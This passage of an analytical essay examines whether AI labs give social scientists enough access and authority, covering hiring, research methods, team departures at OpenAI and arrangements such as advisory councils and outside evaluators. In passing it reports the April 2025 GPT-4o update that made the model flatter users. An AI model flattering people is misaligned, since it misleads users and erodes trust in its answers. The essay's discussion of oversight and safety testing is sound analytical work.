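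The new recruits may not work on hazards. Tiku writes that the three economists will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business. She also reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the most prestigious award in mathematics, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Four famous hires are weak evidence about ordinary recruitment, but they are consistent with a division of labor in which economists study AI's effects for an outside audience while people with technical training work on safety.

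In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper raises an older worry, describing the safety community as "overwhelmingly filled with highly technical people". Both this worry and Farrell's could be right if labs are hiring many social scientists away from universities without giving them much part in deciding what to test.

A shortage of applicants may also limit the number of social scientists in AI labs. Davies and colleagues point out that the leading outlets are mostly journals in social science and mostly conferences in AI, and that interdisciplinary work rarely appears in the top outlets of either field. A young psychologist who spends three years studying chatbots may therefore have a weaker publication record to show a hiring committee than a colleague who stayed within psychology. The labs did not create these incentives, but they could offset them by hiring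 people with unusual records.

### Whether social scientists must pass as engineers

Irving and Askell wrote that their experiments would not require a machine learning background. But according to the cognitive scientist's post, an applicant for a DeepMind job that involved helping with experiments on people said the early interviews included no questions about research with human subjects. The interviewers instead asked about neural networks and set coding and algorithm problems.

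This is a second-hand story about one applicant, and later interviews may have covered experiments. The writer wasn't surprised and thought such a job called for someone who could program and was comfortable with machine learning. Those skills are useful, since a psychologist who can't program would have to ask a colleague every time she wanted to change how the chatbot behaves. But if an early coding test eliminates people, the company never finds out how good they are at noticing dependence or designing an experiment.

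A more recent advertisement gives social science much more weight. OpenAI's *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement* is for a "hands-on empirical social scientist" who will study AI's effects on well-being, social connection, trust and decision-making. The person hired will design randomized experiments, build datasets and analyze the behavior of ChatGPT's users on a large scale. A quantitative economist or psychologist could well have these skills, but many anthropologists would not.

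The three senior economists were professors who got in by another route, having built their reputations on academic research, including work on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI. The claim that social scientists are marginalized is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is plausible for junior researchers who want to work with safety teams. A researcher could test it fairly easily by collecting a year of advertisements for jobs on AI's effects on people and counting how many require programming. Interviews with rejected applicants would also help, because advertisements don't show which skills interviewers test.

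### Experiments, interviews and fieldwork

Sloane and Moss's complaint about methods is now partly out of date. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team says on its web page that it interviews users as well as analyzing their conversations. In March 2026 the company published a study in which nearly 81,000 users described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. Anthropic calls it the largest qualitative study of its kind.

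Who participates matters more for finding new hazards than how many people participate. A person who stopped using Claude after a bad experience is unlikely to answer an invitation sent to Claude's users.

Fieldwork would catch some of what interviews miss. A sociologist who spends a month with ten families might see a teenager take his phone to the bathroom to keep talking to a chatbot, which he might not mention in an interview. The large studies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published rely mainly on logs, experiments and questionnaires, and fieldwork seems to be rare or absent. That is consistent with Sloane and Moss's complaint, but companies that want results quickly and already hold millions of conversations might do little fieldwork even if they had no dislike of qualitative research.

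A developer also has to decide which problems to fix first, and ten families are too few to show how common a problem is. But fieldwork could come first. If the sociologist reports secret late-night use, an analyst can then look in the logs to see how common it is.

### Closures and departures

The best-documented departures of people who studied AI's effects on society happened at OpenAI. Quartz reported that in October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised it on how ready the world was for more capable AI. The team's economic researchers moved under the new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the staff to other teams. The work could continue, but OpenAI lost a group whose job was to consider AI's effects on society together.

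The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time and said that limits on what he could publish had become too much. The economist Tom Cunningham left about a year later. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member of that team reportedly left too.

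Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reported to the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. This reporting line creates a conflict of interest even if everyone in it is honest, because an executive responsible for the company's public standing has a reason to prefer good news. Chatterji has since defended his team's work on different grounds, and Tiku quotes him as writing in July 2026 that quick publication helps policymakers act "while the window for making decisions is still open".

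When Bakalar left, a person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company did not plan to replace her directly. OpenAI replied that ethics is not the job of a single person or team and that several research teams consider it while building models. This is reasonable, since an engineer who thinks about ethics can change a design early. But a hazard can more easily go unaddressed when no single team is responsible for it, as happened with flattery in April 2025.

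These cases are weaker evidence of marginalization than they may seem. People often leave fast-growing companies, and nobody has published data comparing how often social scientists and engineers leave. Ramesh's article also mentions that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's Safety Systems team, recently left. OpenAI gets a lot of press attention, so similar departures elsewhere may have gone unreported. The cases do suggest that economists had trouble publishing unwelcome results, which is a more specific complaint than being few.

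### Whether their findings can stop a release

In principle, OpenAI has allowed problems with a model's behavior to block a launch since May 2025. There is no public example of a social scientist's finding blocking a launch at a frontier lab. The closest case, the well-being council's objection to erotic conversations, was only advice and may not have caused the delay. But companies don't usually announce launches they have abandoned, so there may be examples outsiders haven't heard about.

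A release schedule can leave too little time to produce a finding, so no one has to overrule it. Fortune reports that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. AISI's study of attachment to a warm chatbot took four weeks of conversations, plus time to recruit people and analyze the results. Even a psychologist with full authority to block a launch could not finish such a study in nine days, so she would not have its evidence to justify blocking it.

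A developer could get around this by running a month-long study on an unfinished version of the model, then using a shorter test to check whether the final version behaves similarly. This wouldn't have been enough for the GPT-4o update, whose personality changed late, unless the shorter test had measured flattery.

Davies and colleagues describe an older case from social media, in which internal studies at Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to the algorithms could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. The company shut down the research teams, and it never adopted the changes at scale because they also reduced advertising income. More expertise would not have helped, because the researchers had already found the hazard and a remedy.

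Davies and colleagues hope that self-interest will push AI companies in the other direction. They cite an estimate that prosecutors impose 65 percent lower sanctions on companies with high ratings for environmental and social responsibility. But a company with good lawyers might earn both a high rating and lighter penalties, and the saving would have to be large to outweigh the profits from a popular product. The Facebook example in the same paper is a fairly good argument against relying on self-interest.

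Social scientists aren't the only people in AI labs who lack authority. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

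Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that the company's method of releasing products and improving the safeguards when problems appear "guarantees periodic failures". If he is right, the people responsible for biological and cyber hazards face much the same pressure as a psychologist worried about dependence, although they have the advantage that OpenAI's framework includes thresholds for their subjects.

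### Reasons to doubt the claim

The claim that AI labs shut out social scientists is hard to reconcile with current research. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team and OpenAI's work with clinicians all began after 2019. A critic can still object that the experts often arrive after a hazard has become public, but that doesn't mean the labs exclude them.

Labs might not need more theorists to find some hazards. OpenAI's testers needed a sycophancy score to back up their unease about GPT-4o, and engineers can build one. Finding rare delusions among millions of conversations is largely a problem of classification and sampling, so a good statistician may be more useful than a sociologist who can explain why people believe in conspiracies.

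AI labs still need people who know what their data leave out. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that when policymakers asked about job losses, she had to explain that workers' conversations with ChatGPT gave only part of the answer. An outsourced worker might use ChatGPT happily every day while her employer's client prepares to replace her with an AI agent. An engineer could easily understand this, but an economist is more likely to think of it before designing the study.

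AI labs do employ and consult social scientists, especially quantitative ones. The evidence supports a narrower complaint, that the unsolved problem is mostly what happens to their findings. It is not known whether labs have too few social scientists.

### Ways of bringing the expertise in

A developer can get a psychologist's help by hiring one, paying one as a consultant, appointing one to a council, or giving outside evaluators access to its models. Governments can also employ psychologists in public institutes. The ratings below are judgments based on the cases so far, and the terms of a particular contract could change them.

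| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | High: usage data, colleagues and unreleased models | Low: the company controls their jobs and what they publish | Some, if company rules treat their findings as grounds for delay |
| Paid consultants | The cases and questions the company sends them | Moderate: most have other work, but the company chooses them | Little, though they can help write the tests |
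| Advisory council | The plans the company shares | Moderate: members can object together | None beyond advice |
| External evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to | Fairly high, but they need the company's cooperation next time | Usually none beyond what they can publish |
| Public institute | Public models, and others by agreement | High from companies, lower from the government that funds it | None unless a regulator acts on its findings |

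Staff have the clearest advantage in finding hazards, because they can see how people use a model and question the engineers who built it. But academics can start to lose their independence before they take a job at a company. Stephen Casper, now a professor at Harvard, told Tiku that the prospect of working for an AI company can narrow what academics study and recommend. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, says former academics have sent him papers that their new employers in tech would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so nobody can check his claim or ask them to respond.

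Anthropic says it publishes what it finds. Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute has said that its research produces better data for the world even when the results make AI look bad. The company's study of disempowering conversations gives this claim some support, but outsiders can't tell how many unwelcome findings Anthropic or any other lab leaves unpublished.

External evaluators avoid some of this pressure but depend on staff who know what to show them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reports that the researchers said working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. Written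 rules on what staff may share would protect both the company and its staff better than leaving each employee to guess.

Research grants are another way for labs to pay for expertise without hiring the experts. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026) reports that Anthropic is offering $200 million to the social sciences and asks what they might lose by accepting it. University departments may find the money hard to refuse because public funding is shrinking. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting an independent body choose the projects, including some that question whether a product should exist. Anthropic has also released a dataset for outside research on how people use Claude, which gives academics a little of the access that staff have.

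Public institutes can investigate questions that a company would rather avoid, as AISI did when it studied whether warm chatbots make people dependent. But they also face political pressure, which reportedly kept the results of one US red-teaming exercise unpublished. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, but it must first learn of the hazard, and much of the evidence is in the companies' logs.

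No single arrangement offers good access, independence and the power to stop a launch, so a company would have to combine several. It could let a staff psychologist choose the measure of dependence, have an outside evaluator run the study, and announce in advance which result would delay the release. The company would still make the final decision, but quietly ignoring the result would be much harder.
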